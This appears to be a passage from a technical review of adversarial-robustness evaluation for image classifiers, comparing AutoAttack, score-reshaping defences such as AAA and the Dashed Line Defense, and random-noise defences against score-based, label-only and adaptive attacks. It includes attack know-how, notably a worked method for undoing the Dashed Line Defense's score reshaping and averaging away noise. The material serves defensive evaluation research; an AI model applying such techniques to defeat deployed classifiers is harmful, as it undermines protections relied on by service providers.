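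Evaluation practice has changed since these experiments. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises researchers to check that white-box attacks do better than black-box ones, and to study any images on which only the black-box attack succeeds. Many researchers now use AutoAttack, which combines Square Attack with FAB and versions of APGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size. The main papers behind AutoAttack had about 2,500 citations by the end of 2023, according to *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024). RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Square Attack is the only method in the suite that needs no gradient, but it uses the classifier's scores. The suite has no decision-based attack.

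Boytsov and colleagues built a defence whose robustness AutoAttack estimated very inaccurately. They placed a small denoising network, the front end, before an ordinary classifier with frozen parameters. A skip connection adds the input image to the output of the denoiser's layers, which helps gradients pass through. They trained the front end on adversarial examples for at most one pass through the training data, with a very small learning rate. Every step of the defence is differentiable, and the front end leaves images almost unchanged.

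The experiments also included a random ensemble, which picks one of three networks at random for each query. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 classifiers on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with an ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 8/255. Finite-difference PGD estimates the gradient from the classifier's scores.

| Defence | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | Finite-difference PGD | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
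| None | 91% | 0% | 1% | 3% | – |
| Front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Random ensemble | 92% | 2% | 76% | 66% | – |
| Random ensemble with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 64% | 3% |

The front end alone stops PGD but not Square Attack, so AutoAttack would have revealed the problem. The random ensemble alone stops Square Attack but not PGD. Successive queries may reach networks with different margins for the same image, and this difference can hide the effect of a new square, much as random noise does. PGD still works because the three networks share a design, so an image that fools one usually fools the others. When the defence combines front ends with random choice, each part blocks the attacks that get past the other.

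The error was largest when the classifiers had also received mild adversarial training, with a budget of 2/255. For a single network with a front end, AutoAttack's gradient attacks left 92.4% accuracy, and Square Attack reduced this to 41.0%. For the random ensemble, the gradient attacks again left 92.4%, but adding Square Attack reduced it only to 90.8%, while a suitable attack reduced it to 18.2%. Random choice thus increased the overestimate from about 26 percentage points to about 73. The best CIFAR-10 defence on RobustBench scored 71.1% at the time, although the leaderboard does not accept random models.

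AutoAttack warns the user when it detects a random defence and suggests a version made for such defences. That version contains only gradient attacks, so a user who follows the suggestion no longer runs Square Attack. AutoAttack can cope with random choice when the gradients are informative. In another test, Boytsov and colleagues built random ensembles from three different network designs without front ends. Ordinary PGD left 64–67% accuracy, while AutoAttack left 29–47%, slightly below the individual networks' average accuracy under PGD.

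Two attacks exposed the front end's weakness, and both relied on how little it changes the image. BPDA skips the front end when computing the gradient and uses the gradient of the classifier behind it. The transfer attack, which produced the 18.2% figure, creates adversarial examples on the bare classifier and submits them to the full defence. Both attacks need access to that classifier. The researchers did not run a decision-based attack. A single network with a front end returns fixed labels, and BPDA shows that adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget, so a label-only attacker with enough queries should be able to find many of them. The random ensemble is harder to attack this way because its labels vary wherever the three networks disagree.

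Boytsov and colleagues released the work as a preprint in February 2024 and revised it in August 2025. It also appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, and the published abstract still attributes the effect to gradient masking.

### Interpreting success and failure

When a black-box attack beats a white-box one, the gradient search has failed, usually because the defence obfuscates gradients, though the white-box attack may also have had too few steps or a poor step size. The white-box attack is normally stronger against networks with ordinary adversarial training. In tests by Boytsov and colleagues, one such ResNet-18 kept 42% accuracy under PGD and 53% under its black-box, finite-difference version. A standard ResNet-18 with the front end kept 88% under PGD and 5% under the finite-difference version. Andriushchenko and colleagues recommend Square Attack, another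 black-box attack, to estimate robustness better when a model masks its gradients.

The failure of a decision-based attack does not show that a network is robust, because the attack may have run out of queries. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network mentioned earlier, HopSkipJump's median perturbation was still 0.56 after 1,000 queries. An experimenter who stopped there and used an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would have wrongly counted at least half the images as robust.

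*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) makes this weaker inference when it concludes that similar results across white-box and black-box attacks indicate "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". HopSkipJump succeeded on 18.7% of inputs with at most 3,000 queries, and Square Attack succeeded on 24.3% with at most 5,000. But the defence also rounds its inputs to fewer levels, which can erase the very small changes in a HopSkipJump probe. To distinguish robustness from a stalled search, the experimenter would need to run the same attack on the undefended detector and check whether more queries raise the success rate.

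Other recent evaluations compare white-box attacks mainly with score-based ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that Square Attack did worse than APGD and FAB, as expected if the gradients are sound. *FrameShield* (2025), a defence for systems that detect unusual events in video, lost less performance under NES and another query attack than under PGD with 1,000 steps. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues use SPSA, which also estimates gradients from scores, to check for gradient masking in classifiers that are not neural networks.

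These comparisons can detect masking but cannot rule it out, since a defence may cause both kinds of attack to miss adversarial examples that exist. For example, Square Attack lowered the accuracy of the random ensemble with adversarial training by only 1.6 points after the gradient attacks had finished. An experimenter who looked only at AutoAttack's results would have found this small drop reassuring.

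Transfer attacks are an even weaker check, because they can fail just because the substitute model differs too much from the target. *Fluently Lying* (2026) tested an object detector and found that transfer attacks had almost no effect, while white-box attacks had a large one. The paper treats this result, along with other tests, as evidence against obfuscation and leaves query attacks to future work.

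Some researchers inspect the gradient directly. *DRIFT* (2025), a defence that filters images, reports gradients of ordinary size that closely match finite-difference slopes, and concludes that they are not masked. But Boytsov and colleagues also found no infinite or undefined gradients in their front-end networks, and only 10–30% of the values were close to zero. A finite-difference test confirms that the computed slope is correct at one point, but the attacker may still get stuck a few steps later.

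A more telling test removes the perturbation limit. An attacker who can change every pixel by any amount can turn the image into anything, so accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) applied gradient attacks to networks for reading ballots and found that one network kept 16% accuracy even with an ℓ∞ budget of 255/255. The researchers took this as a sign of gradient masking and worked to improve their attack. Boytsov and colleagues saw the same sign in their front-end networks at the maximum budget.

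Athalye and colleagues argue that artificially limiting an attacker's computing power, for instance to a few thousand steps, is not meaningful. A query limit can be realistic for a deployed service, and a defence that makes an attack run out of queries has some value there. But a researcher testing whether adversarial examples still exist near an image has the model and can keep querying it until the attack stops improving.

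## Experiments comparing score reshaping with random noise

According to the theory, reshaping scores should stop attacks that use scores but have no effect on those that use only labels, while random noise should slow both. Several teams have tested these defences by running standard attacks with their usual settings. They did not adapt the attacks to the defences, so the attacks treated every answer from the classifier as exact.

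### Attacks that read the scores

Chen and colleagues tested AAA and input noise on the same networks with five score-based attacks, four of which appeared earlier in this report. The fifth, Bandits, estimates gradients with fewer queries by reusing earlier estimates and assuming that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. The table shows the percentage of images that a WideResNet-28 (CIFAR-10) and a WideResNet-50 (ImageNet) still classified correctly after 2,500 queries. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet (an ℓ∞ limit).

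| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, AAA | ImageNet, no defence | ImageNet, noise | ImageNet, AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.78 | 91.05 | 94.84 | 77.11 | 75.32 | 77.17 |
| Square Attack | 0.09 | 49.15 | 80.59 | 9.25 | 50.54 | 62.51 |
| SignHunter | 0.04 | 47.82 | 76.71 | 13.88 | 52.98 | 56.80 |
| SimBA | 3.95 | 64.34 | 83.36 | 20.90 | 63.27 | 67.14 |
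| NES | 12.24 | 68.19 | 85.95 | 64.93 | 66.05 | 67.06 |
| Bandits | 41.03 | 41.65 | 78.36 | 65.77 | 61.38 | 70.53 |

AAA did better than noise in every row without lowering clean accuracy, while noise lowered it by 3.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues give the noise's variance as 0.02, but they were following Qin and colleagues, who use 0.02 as the standard deviation ν. A variance of 0.02 would mean a ν of 0.14, which would almost certainly have lowered accuracy much more. Byun and colleagues lost 3.8 points on their own CIFAR-10 network with a ν of 0.02.

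On CIFAR-10, noise widened the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy from 3.52% without a defence to 6.32%, while AAA narrowed it to 2.46%. AAA took about 14% more computing time per image.

Square Attack made nearly all its progress against AAA in the first 100 queries. Accuracy was 81.36% at that point and fell by less than one percentage point over the next 2,400. This fits AAA's design, since an attacker who doesn't succeed early gets trapped in an interval. With random noise, accuracy fell from 60.83% to 49.15% over the same queries, so the attacker was still finding adversarial examples.

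AAA's advantage over random noise grew with the perturbation budget. Under Square Attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the CIFAR-10 network kept 66.18% accuracy with noise and 92.63% with AAA. At a budget of 2.5, it kept 20.47% with noise and 63.46% with AAA.

AAA was less effective against QueryNet, an attack that trains three substitute networks to imitate the target. QueryNet cut accuracy to 49.63% with AAA and to 0.03% without a defence. The substitutes probably helped because the attacker could also get directions from them, not only from the small score changes that AAA reverses.

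Some rows provide little evidence about either defence. NES left the undefended ImageNet network at 64.93% accuracy, so the attack barely worked and no defence could have improved the result by much. Bandits was also weak in these tests, but it was more effective when Qin and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. In their tests, Bandits failed on only 3% of CIFAR-10 images against an undefended WideResNet, but on 69.6% against a network defended by random noise with a ν of 0.02.

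### What counts as a successful attack

The comparison may also understate the protection that noise gives. With the ImageNet settings that Chen and colleagues used, NES needs at least 100 queries for one gradient estimate, so it can hardly have changed the image by its hundredth query. At that point the undefended network still had its full clean accuracy of 77.11%, but the accuracy of the network with noise had dropped from 75.32% to 71.33%. Most likely, the noise itself produced a wrong label on one of the queries, and the experiment counted this as a success for the attacker.

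To guard against such accidents, Nguyen and colleagues send the image nine more times, outside the query budget, when an attack seems to have succeeded. They count a success only if most of the answers are wrong. They also ran Square Attack without this check on ViT, a transformer-based image classifier. After 10,000 queries on ImageNet, the network with input noise kept 58.1% accuracy with the check and 44.0% without it. The two runs may have differed in other ways, because the undefended network's accuracy after 1,000 queries also changed, from 5.7% to 10.3%. Still, the 14-point drop is larger than the 12-point gap between noise and AAA under Square Attack on ImageNet in the previous table.

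The right rule depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker needs only one wrong answer, as with an upload filter, the lower figure is the relevant one.

### How much the results for noise vary

Published results for input noise under Square Attack differ widely, even on the same dataset. Qin and colleagues found that the attack failed on 30.1% of CIFAR-10 and 35.3% of ImageNet images when ν was 0.02. *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*, which proposes alternatives to Gaussian noise, reports ResNet-50 accuracies of 53.5% on CIFAR-10 and 18.1% on ImageNet.

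Nguyen and colleagues chose the noise size for each network so that clean accuracy fell by about the same amount in each. With a loss of about two points on ImageNet, accuracy after 10,000 queries was 17.8% for VGG19, 39.8% for ResNet50, and 60.9% and 66.0% for the transformers ViT and DeiT. Without noise, all four scored 0.2% or less. The choice of network mattered at least as much as anything else the defender did. ResNet50 kept more than twice the accuracy that the other study reports for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so differences in settings or in the definition of success must also matter a lot.

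More noise did not always help. When Nguyen and colleagues added enough noise to raise the loss in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about two points to about four, ResNet50's accuracy under Square Attack rose from 48.8% to 54.8%, but ViT's stayed at 61%. ViT's lack of improvement may be the saturation that the arctan formula predicts.

The perturbation budget had a larger effect. After 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, SignHunter reduced the accuracy of a VGG19 with input noise to 22.7% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and to 1.2% at a budget of 0.1. SignHunter uses its whole budget as its probe size, so doubling the budget also made the probes larger relative to the noise.

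### The same defences against attacks that read labels

Chen and colleagues did not run a label-only attack against AAA or noise. Nguyen and colleagues ran two, RayS and SignFlip, against both defences and against their own feature noise. These are their CIFAR-10 results, as percentages of images classified correctly:

| Network | Defence | No attack | RayS | SignFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | None | 97.66 | 0.1 | 20.5 |
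| ResNet50 | AAA | 97.70 | 0.1 | 20.4 |
| ResNet50 | Input noise | 93.52 | 12.0 | 85.5 |
| ResNet50 | Feature noise | 92.10 | 14.4 | 82.5 |
| VGG19 | None | 96.28 | 0.0 | 6.4 |
| VGG19 | AAA | 96.30 | 0.1 | 5.7 |
| VGG19 | Input noise | 93.42 | 8.1 | 86.0 |
| VGG19 | Feature noise | 93.48 | 15.4 | 76.5 |

AAA changed the results for at most a few images in a thousand, as expected from the proof about unchanged labels. The same should hold for the Dashed Line Defense and the Gradient Confusion Defense.

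Input noise almost stopped SignFlip. It raised accuracy under attack by 65 points on ResNet50 and nearly 80 points on VGG19, while lowering clean accuracy by 4.1 and 2.9 points. For the same losses in clean accuracy, the gains under RayS were only 11.9 and 8.1 points. Of the five attacks in this study, RayS would be an attacker's best choice against the ResNet50 with input noise. Square Attack and SignHunter use the model's scores, but after 10,000 queries they still left accuracy at 54.8% and 29.8% on a nearly identical setup.

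Nguyen and colleagues remark on the strength of RayS but do not explain it. A plausible reason is that RayS can tolerate fairly large errors. It starts by flipping the signs of large blocks of the image, which can change the distance to the boundary by much more than the noise does. It also needs only a direction in which the boundary lies within the ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The networks took images of 224 × 224 pixels, so changing every value by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 length of about 19. Noise with a ν of 0.01 typically moves an image only about 0.01 towards or away from the boundary. SignFlip makes smaller changes, and a single false answer can leave it on the wrong side of the boundary.

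Nguyen and colleagues do not give the number of queries that RayS and SignFlip used, so these figures can't show how many more queries an attack needs when noise is added. The figures do show that an attacker who sees only labels isn't always at a disadvantage.

The ImageNet results allow a more complete comparison because both kinds of attack were tested on the same networks with the same strength of noise. Square Attack and NES were each allowed 1,000 queries.

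| Network | Defence | No attack | Square Attack | NES | RayS | SignFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | None | 74.21 | 0.1 | 19.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| VGG19 | AAA | 74.24 | 27.1 | 58.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| VGG19 | Input noise | 71.43 | 18.7 | 47.4 | 6.6 | 53.3 |
| VGG19 | Feature noise | 71.21 | 23.3 | 55.1 | 10.0 | 46.9 |
| ViT | None | 79.15 | 5.7 | 45.7 | 1.7 | 9.7 |
| ViT | AAA | 79.14 | 66.6 | 73.7 | 2.2 | 9.7 |
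| ViT | Input noise | 77.09 | 61.3 | 70.6 | 41.3 | 70.3 |
| ViT | Feature noise | 77.18 | 63.7 | 72.2 | 41.0 | 70.1 |

Nguyen and colleagues label the AAA figures for Square Attack and NES as CIFAR-10 results, probably by mistake, since the noise figures beside them are identical to the paper's ImageNet results.

AAA is the best defence in both score-based columns, but its lead over feature noise is only 1.5 to 3.8 points, and it gives no protection in the label-only columns. Noise is therefore the better choice for a provider who cannot rule out label-only attacks and can accept losing two or three points of clean accuracy. ViT with noise kept about 41% accuracy even under RayS, far more than any of the CIFAR-10 networks. A ViT on CIFAR-10 kept only 16.0% with input noise and 17.5% with feature noise, so the transformer design alone does not explain the difference.

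### Attacks that work close to the boundary

Byun and colleagues tested input noise against four other label-only attacks: the Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and GeoDA, which estimates the boundary's normal by assuming that the boundary is nearly flat near the image. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 1,000 images, an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The ImageNet experiments used 250 images, an ℓ2 budget of 5.0 and a limit of 20,000 queries. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower numbers are better for the defender.

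| Attack | CIFAR-10, no noise | CIFAR-10, ν = 0.001 | CIFAR-10, ν = 0.01 | ImageNet, no noise | ImageNet, ν = 0.001 | ImageNet, ν = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 84.6 | 61.3 | 20.0 | – | – | – |
| Sign-OPT | 91.2 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 88.0 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| HopSkipJump | 89.2 | 81.9 | 22.7 | 99.6 | 32.4 | 8.4 |
| GeoDA | 76.5 | 12.2 | 12.4 | 72.0 | 9.2 | 7.6 |

With ν at 0.01, none of these attacks succeeded on more than 23% of images. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.7 on ImageNet, from 76.13% to 75.47%. These attacks all depend on small differences near the decision boundary, which may be why noise hurt them much more than RayS. But the studies also used different norms and networks, so we can't attribute the contrast to the attacks alone.

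Sign-OPT and GeoDA did at most slightly better against noise with ν = 0.001 than with ν = 0.01. HopSkipJump did much better against the smaller noise, which slowed the attack but did not stop it. On CIFAR-10, its success rate at ν = 0.001 rose from 48.1% after 2,000 queries to 67.6% after 5,000 and 81.9% after 10,000.

Byun and colleagues also ran three score-based attacks on ImageNet: two versions of SimBA and a version of Bandits. Across these and the three label-only attacks, the average success rate after 20,000 queries was 87.9% without noise, 29.5% with a ν of 0.001 and 10.0% with a ν of 0.01. Contrary to the general pattern, Bandits succeeded more often against the larger noise (16.4%) than the smaller (8.4%). Byun and colleagues do not explain this, but the larger noise may have produced more wrong labels by chance.

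Randomly resizing and padding each image also makes the answers unreliable. In the same ImageNet experiments, this held Sign-OPT to 13.2%, GeoDA to 15.2% and HopSkipJump to 16.0%, with an average of 22.5% over all six attacks. But it lowered clean accuracy to 74.26% and slowed the network by enlarging the images. Noise with a ν of 0.01 gave better protection and had smaller drawbacks. Two older defences that add noise inside the network, Random Self-Ensemble and Parametric Noise Injection, held the four label-only attacks to between 15.8% and 23.4% on CIFAR-10. Their clean accuracy was only 83.40% and 85.15%, compared with 90.57% for input noise.

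### Input noise or feature noise

Nguyen and colleagues argue that noise should go into a hidden layer. The table compares this feature noise with input noise on CIFAR-10 after 10,000 queries. The noise lowered each network's clean accuracy by between 1.4 and 2.1 points. Each cell gives the accuracy with input noise first, then with feature noise.

| Network | Square Attack | NES | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|
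| ResNet50 | 48.8 / 52.8 | 85.4 / 86.2 | 26.0 / 30.6 |
| VGG19 | 27.1 / 58.4 | 58.0 / 77.9 | 21.8 / 42.4 |
| DeiT | 67.6 / 67.9 | 90.0 / 88.3 | 39.2 / 43.4 |
| ViT | 61.2 / 62.7 | 87.0 / 85.6 | 33.3 / 40.7 |

Feature noise protected VGG19 far better than input noise did, but elsewhere its advantage was modest, and on both transformers NES was slightly more effective against feature noise than against input noise. On ImageNet, in the setting with a smaller loss of clean accuracy, ResNet50 kept 39.5% accuracy under Square Attack with input noise and 36.0% with feature noise. Nguyen and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that feature noise "consistently" does better against Square Attack and SignHunter.

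The label-only results are also mixed. Feature noise raised VGG19's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 8.1% to 15.4% under RayS but lowered it from 86.0% to 76.5% under SignFlip. The ResNet50 figures are harder to interpret because feature noise lowered that network's clean accuracy by 1.4 points more than input noise did.

The protection also depends on which layer receives the noise. With noise that lowered clean accuracy by about four points, VGG19's accuracy under Square Attack was 41.0% when the noise was in layer 1, 68.9% in layer 8 and 55.9% in layer 15. For ViT, the last of the four layers tested was the best, at 78.0%. A defender would have to test several layers of their own network, whereas input noise has only one setting to choose.

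### Combining the defences with training

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the images, and noise makes the boundary harder to find, so the two might reinforce each other. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 ResNet20 with 1,000 queries per attack. Under Square Attack, accuracy was 32.5% with adversarial training, 37.6% with feature noise and 77.8% with both. Under SignHunter, it was 31.7%, 41.7% and 67.0%. Under Square Attack, accuracy with both defences was higher than the sum of the accuracies with each alone. The researchers give no clean accuracies beside these figures, so it is unclear how much accuracy the combination loses on clean images.

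Qin and colleagues report how much the noise reduces accuracy. They also tested networks fine-tuned with Gaussian noise. Their attackers tuned the probe size and averaged repeated queries where this helped, so standard attacks would presumably have failed more often. The table shows the percentage of Square Attack attempts that failed.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack failed | ImageNet, clean accuracy | ImageNet, attack failed |
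|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.60 | 2.0 | 74.90 | 0.0 |
| Noise, ν = 0.02 | 93.60 | 11.6 | 73.00 | 10.1 |
| Fine-tuning and noise, ν = 0.05 | 92.40 | 37.8 | 71.15 | 14.6 |
| Adversarial training | 89.48 | 49.9 | 61.60 | 15.9 |
| Adversarial training and noise, ν = 0.05 | 87.40 | 73.0 | 58.15 | 38.6 |

Fine-tuning looks worthwhile on CIFAR-10, where it more than tripled the failure rate and lowered clean accuracy by another 1.2 points. On ImageNet it lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points and raised the failure rate by only 4.5 points, though it helped more against NES, which failed on 42.1% of images instead of 24.5%. Adding noise to an adversarially trained network lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on ImageNet, on top of the large loss from the training itself, although Qin and colleagues write that it maintains clean accuracy.

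AAA gains less from adversarial training. Under Square Attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 80.13% accuracy with AAA and adversarial training together and 80.59% with AAA alone, and the training lowered clean accuracy to 87.02%. But with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, adding adversarial training raised accuracy from 63.46% to 73.72%. The combination might help more against label-only attacks, because adversarial training moves the decision boundary and AAA doesn't, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

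Noise is also not enough on its own against an attacker who has substitute models. Byun and colleagues ran the Subspace Attack, which takes promising directions from the gradients of such models and tests them with queries. Noise alone did not stop it on ImageNet. Adversarial training combined with noise at ν = 0.01 reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 42.4% after 20,000 queries. Most of those successes were images that the defended network had misclassified before the attack, and without them the rate was 16.4%.

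The same way of counting makes adversarial training look worse in their other experiments. HopSkipJump succeeded on 36.0% of images against the adversarially trained network and 8.4% against noise. But the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy was only 57.9%, so it had probably misclassified about a quarter of the images before the attack.

### Whether the adversarial examples were still there

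An attack can fail because no adversarial example lies within the budget, or because one exists but the attacker could not find it. White-box tests help to tell these cases apart. Nguyen and colleagues ran PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 on the CIFAR-10 VGG19 with feature noise. PGD reduced accuracy to 6.06%, compared with 3.71% when the network had no noise. Square Attack, with a larger budget of 0.05 and 10,000 queries, left the same noisy network at 58.4%. Most of the images that survived Square Attack must therefore have had adversarial examples within its budget. ViT kept more accuracy under PGD (26.01%), but still far less than under Square Attack (62.7%).

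The noise sometimes led attackers away from the original image. When Sign-OPT was run on ImageNet without noise, the average ℓ2 distance between the images it was querying and the originals fell from 9.71 after 5,000 queries to 2.38 after 20,000. With noise at ν = 0.01, the average distance grew from 41.37 to 87.94, although the attack needed to get below 5.0. Byun and colleagues present this as evidence of strong defence. It also shows that the attack was malfunctioning, because an attacker who noticed the growing distance could at least have gone back to the closest misclassified image and checked it again.

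## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the defence

Standard attacks treat every answer as exact and always choose the lower score. An attacker who suspects a defence can change either behaviour, and several teams have measured how much protection the defence then provides.

### Reversing the search

AAA's linear version makes the shown margin rise as the true margin falls, so an attacker can respond by keeping the changes that raise the shown margin. Chen and colleagues tested two such variants of Square Attack on their CIFAR-10 network, one that always searches in the opposite direction and one that searches both ways. Each attack had 100 queries, and the table gives the network's remaining accuracy.

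| Defence | Standard search | Two-way search | Opposite search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.38 | 57.09 | 94.78 |
| AAA, linear | 81.36 | 62.91 | 57.31 |
| AAA, sine | 78.34 | 76.69 | 76.41 |

Opposite search defeated the linear version on many images, but it is useless against an undefended network. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that adapting takes extra queries in practice, because attackers don't know which defence they face and must find out. They also conclude that the sine version misleads attackers whichever way they search.

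A hundred queries is a short test of that claim. Fu and colleagues allowed 2,500 and used a rule that doesn't require the attacker to diagnose the defence. The attacker starts by lowering the shown margin as usual, switches to raising it after 23 failures in a row, and switches back when that also stalls.

The sine curve shows why reversal can work. An attacker stuck at a true margin of about 4.3 can switch to raising the shown margin while the true one falls to 1.7. After a second switch, both fall together until the label changes. But the attacker can also go the wrong way at 4.3, because raising the true margin also raises the shown one. On the linear curve, a single switch takes the attacker from just below 6 to the boundary, which probably explains why reversal does more damage there.

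Fu and colleagues also tried two ways of escaping from traps. In one, the attacker accepts a worse-looking image half the time. In the other, simulated annealing, the attacker accepts almost anything at first and becomes stricter later. These are their results for RegNet-Y, a convolutional network, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05:

| Defence | Standard | Reversing | Accepting half | Annealing |
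|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 6.9 | 32.4 | 61.5 |
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 49.8 | 57.6 | 56.7 | 62.5 |
| AAA, linear | 79.9 | 17.5 | 76.7 | 68.5 |
| AAA, sine | 61.7 | 41.5 | 62.1 | 62.6 |
| Dashed Line Defense | 76.4 | 77.7 | 69.4 | 66.3 |

Reversing cut the sine version from 61.7% to 41.5% and the linear one from 79.9% to 17.5%. On WideResNet-50 it left them at 36.8% and 22.2%, and on MaxViT, a transformer, at 56.3% and 40.6%. If the network has no defence, an attacker who reverses anyway loses about four percentage points on RegNet-Y and WideResNet-50, a small loss for being prepared in case there is one, but 24 points on MaxViT.

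The sine version's apparent resistance in the earlier test therefore depended on the attack. The two experiments used different networks, perturbation budgets, search rules and numbers of queries, so it's unclear which difference mattered most.

Reversing the attack's direction would presumably achieve little against the Gradient Confusion Defense. On CIFAR-10, the gradient it showed was on average less than 30 degrees from the true one, so the usual direction was already roughly right.

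### How bad the Dashed Line's worst case is

The Dashed Line Defense withstood reversing, as it was designed to. Its accuracy was lowest under annealing, at 66.3% on RegNet-Y, 60.9% on WideResNet-50 and 81.4% on MaxViT. Fu and colleagues present these figures as the result when attacker and defender both use their best strategies.

Annealing is a poor attack, though. It left the undefended networks with accuracies of 61.5%, 58.1% and 78.0%, so the defence added only 3 to 5 points. In a second set of tests, with an ℓ2 budget of 10 and 1,500 queries, the defence changed accuracy by about one point or less on all three networks.

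The attack is weak because of its settings. The annealing temperature starts at 25, and the attacker accepts a change that raises the shown margin by r with probability exp(−r/25). The attacker therefore accepts even a rise of 6, a whole interval, 79% of the time. The temperature takes about 230 steps to halve, so for the first few hundred queries the attacker moves almost at random and hardly uses the scores. It therefore makes little difference to the attack whether the scores are accurate or misleading.

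The table supports the claim that the Dashed Line Defense has the best minimum across these four search rules. Fu and colleagues make the stronger claim that the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could gain by switching. But a defender of RegNet-Y who expected the attacker to use annealing would do better with AAA's linear version, at 68.5%. The comparison with input noise is also incomplete, since none of the four rules repeats a query to average the noise away.

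A stronger attack follows from the defence's own formulas. Fu and colleagues rely on the attacker being unable to tell whether a shown margin comes from the upper branch or the lower one. In fact the shown value gives the branch away. With τ = 6 and h = 0.3, shown margins in the first interval lie above 1.8 on the upper branch and below it on the lower branch. The attacker can then solve for the true margin:

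- A shown margin of 5.23 is above 1.8, so the true margin is (5.23 − 1.8) / 0.7 = 4.9.
- A shown margin of 0.60 is below 1.8, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.60) / 0.3 = 4.0.

The same calculation works in every interval once the attacker subtracts the interval's lower end. An attacker who knows τ and h and receives precise scores can therefore undo the defence and run an ordinary Square Attack, which left the undefended RegNet-Y at 3.1%. An attacker who doesn't know the settings could move an image in tiny steps and look for values of τ and h that make the recovered margin change smoothly. Fu and colleagues did not test this. Rounding the scores would make the recovered margin less exact, particularly on the lower branch, where any error grows by a factor of 3.3.

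This also affects the random variant that they set aside because an attacker could repeat a query until both branches appeared. They put the average number of queries needed at five, but with even odds it is three, as with tossing a coin until both sides have come up. An attacker who knows the settings needs only one query.

An attacker can reverse AAA's linear curve too, because reflecting a margin twice about the middle of its interval restores it. For the altered cat photograph, a second reflection turns the shown 5.3 back into 0.7. AAA's adjustment for confidence shifts the shown values, so the attacker would recover the margin only approximately. The sine curve is harder to reverse this way, because most shown values correspond to three different true margins.

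### Ignoring the scores

An attacker's simplest adaptation to a defence that reshapes scores is to switch to a label-only attack. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues tested their own defence against this switch.

In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, RayS did about as well against AAA as against an undefended network. The same should hold for the Dashed Line Defense, because it leaves the labels unchanged. The "worst case" accuracy of 66.3% therefore applies only to attackers who use the scores as shown.

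Chen and colleagues tested a smaller change, in which the attacker still trusts the scores but combines them differently. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with AAA, Square Attack left accuracy at 82.92% when it used the logit margin, 82.67% with the difference in probabilities and 82.57% with the cross-entropy loss. The similar results are unsurprising, because a misleading gap between the top two logits makes all three measures misleading.

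### Averaging away the noise

An attacker can't undo random noise by inverting a curve, but can send each image M times and average the scores, which divides the noise by √M. Qin and colleagues write that this averaging attack has only a "limited effect" on their input noise. The table shows the percentage of attacks that failed with ν = 0.02. Each attack had 10,000 queries in total, including repeats. ZO-signSGD is a gradient estimator similar to NES, and ECO is a search attack.

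| Attack | CIFAR-10, M = 1 | CIFAR-10, M = 5 | CIFAR-10, M = 10 | ImageNet, M = 1 | ImageNet, M = 5 | ImageNet, M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 30.1 | 16.2 | 12.1 | 35.3 | 20.0 | 17.1 |
| SignHunter | 36.7 | 22.4 | 19.1 | 53.2 | 45.6 | 43.1 |
| SimBA | 65.0 | 46.7 | 39.6 | 89.1 | 87.8 | 86.9 |
| Bandits | 69.6 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 60.4 | 52.3 | 49.0 |
| NES | 48.4 | 45.2 | 44.3 | 76.2 | 77.5 | 78.1 |
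| ZO-signSGD | 49.3 | 44.8 | 42.1 | 82.5 | 84.2 | 86.1 |
| ECO | 72.0 | 76.1 | 79.3 | 66.6 | 67.8 | 69.2 |

Averaging removed more than half of the protection against Square Attack on both datasets, without extra queries. This matters because a defender has to plan for the most effective attack, and Square Attack was already the strongest in the table. "Limited" is a fair description of the lower rows, and the gain from M = 5 to M = 10 is usually smaller than the gain from M = 1 to M = 5.

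The rows may differ because Square Attack and SignHunter decide about one change at a time, while gradient estimators such as NES already average over many directions. In Square Attack and SignHunter, a score that looks good by chance can block real improvements for a long while, so each decision gains from a more reliable score. For NES, querying ten new directions cancels the noise as well as repeating one direction ten times and gives more information about the gradient, so repeats are a poor use of queries. This explanation doesn't fit every attack, since Bandits estimates gradients and gained from averaging, while ECO searches and did worse.

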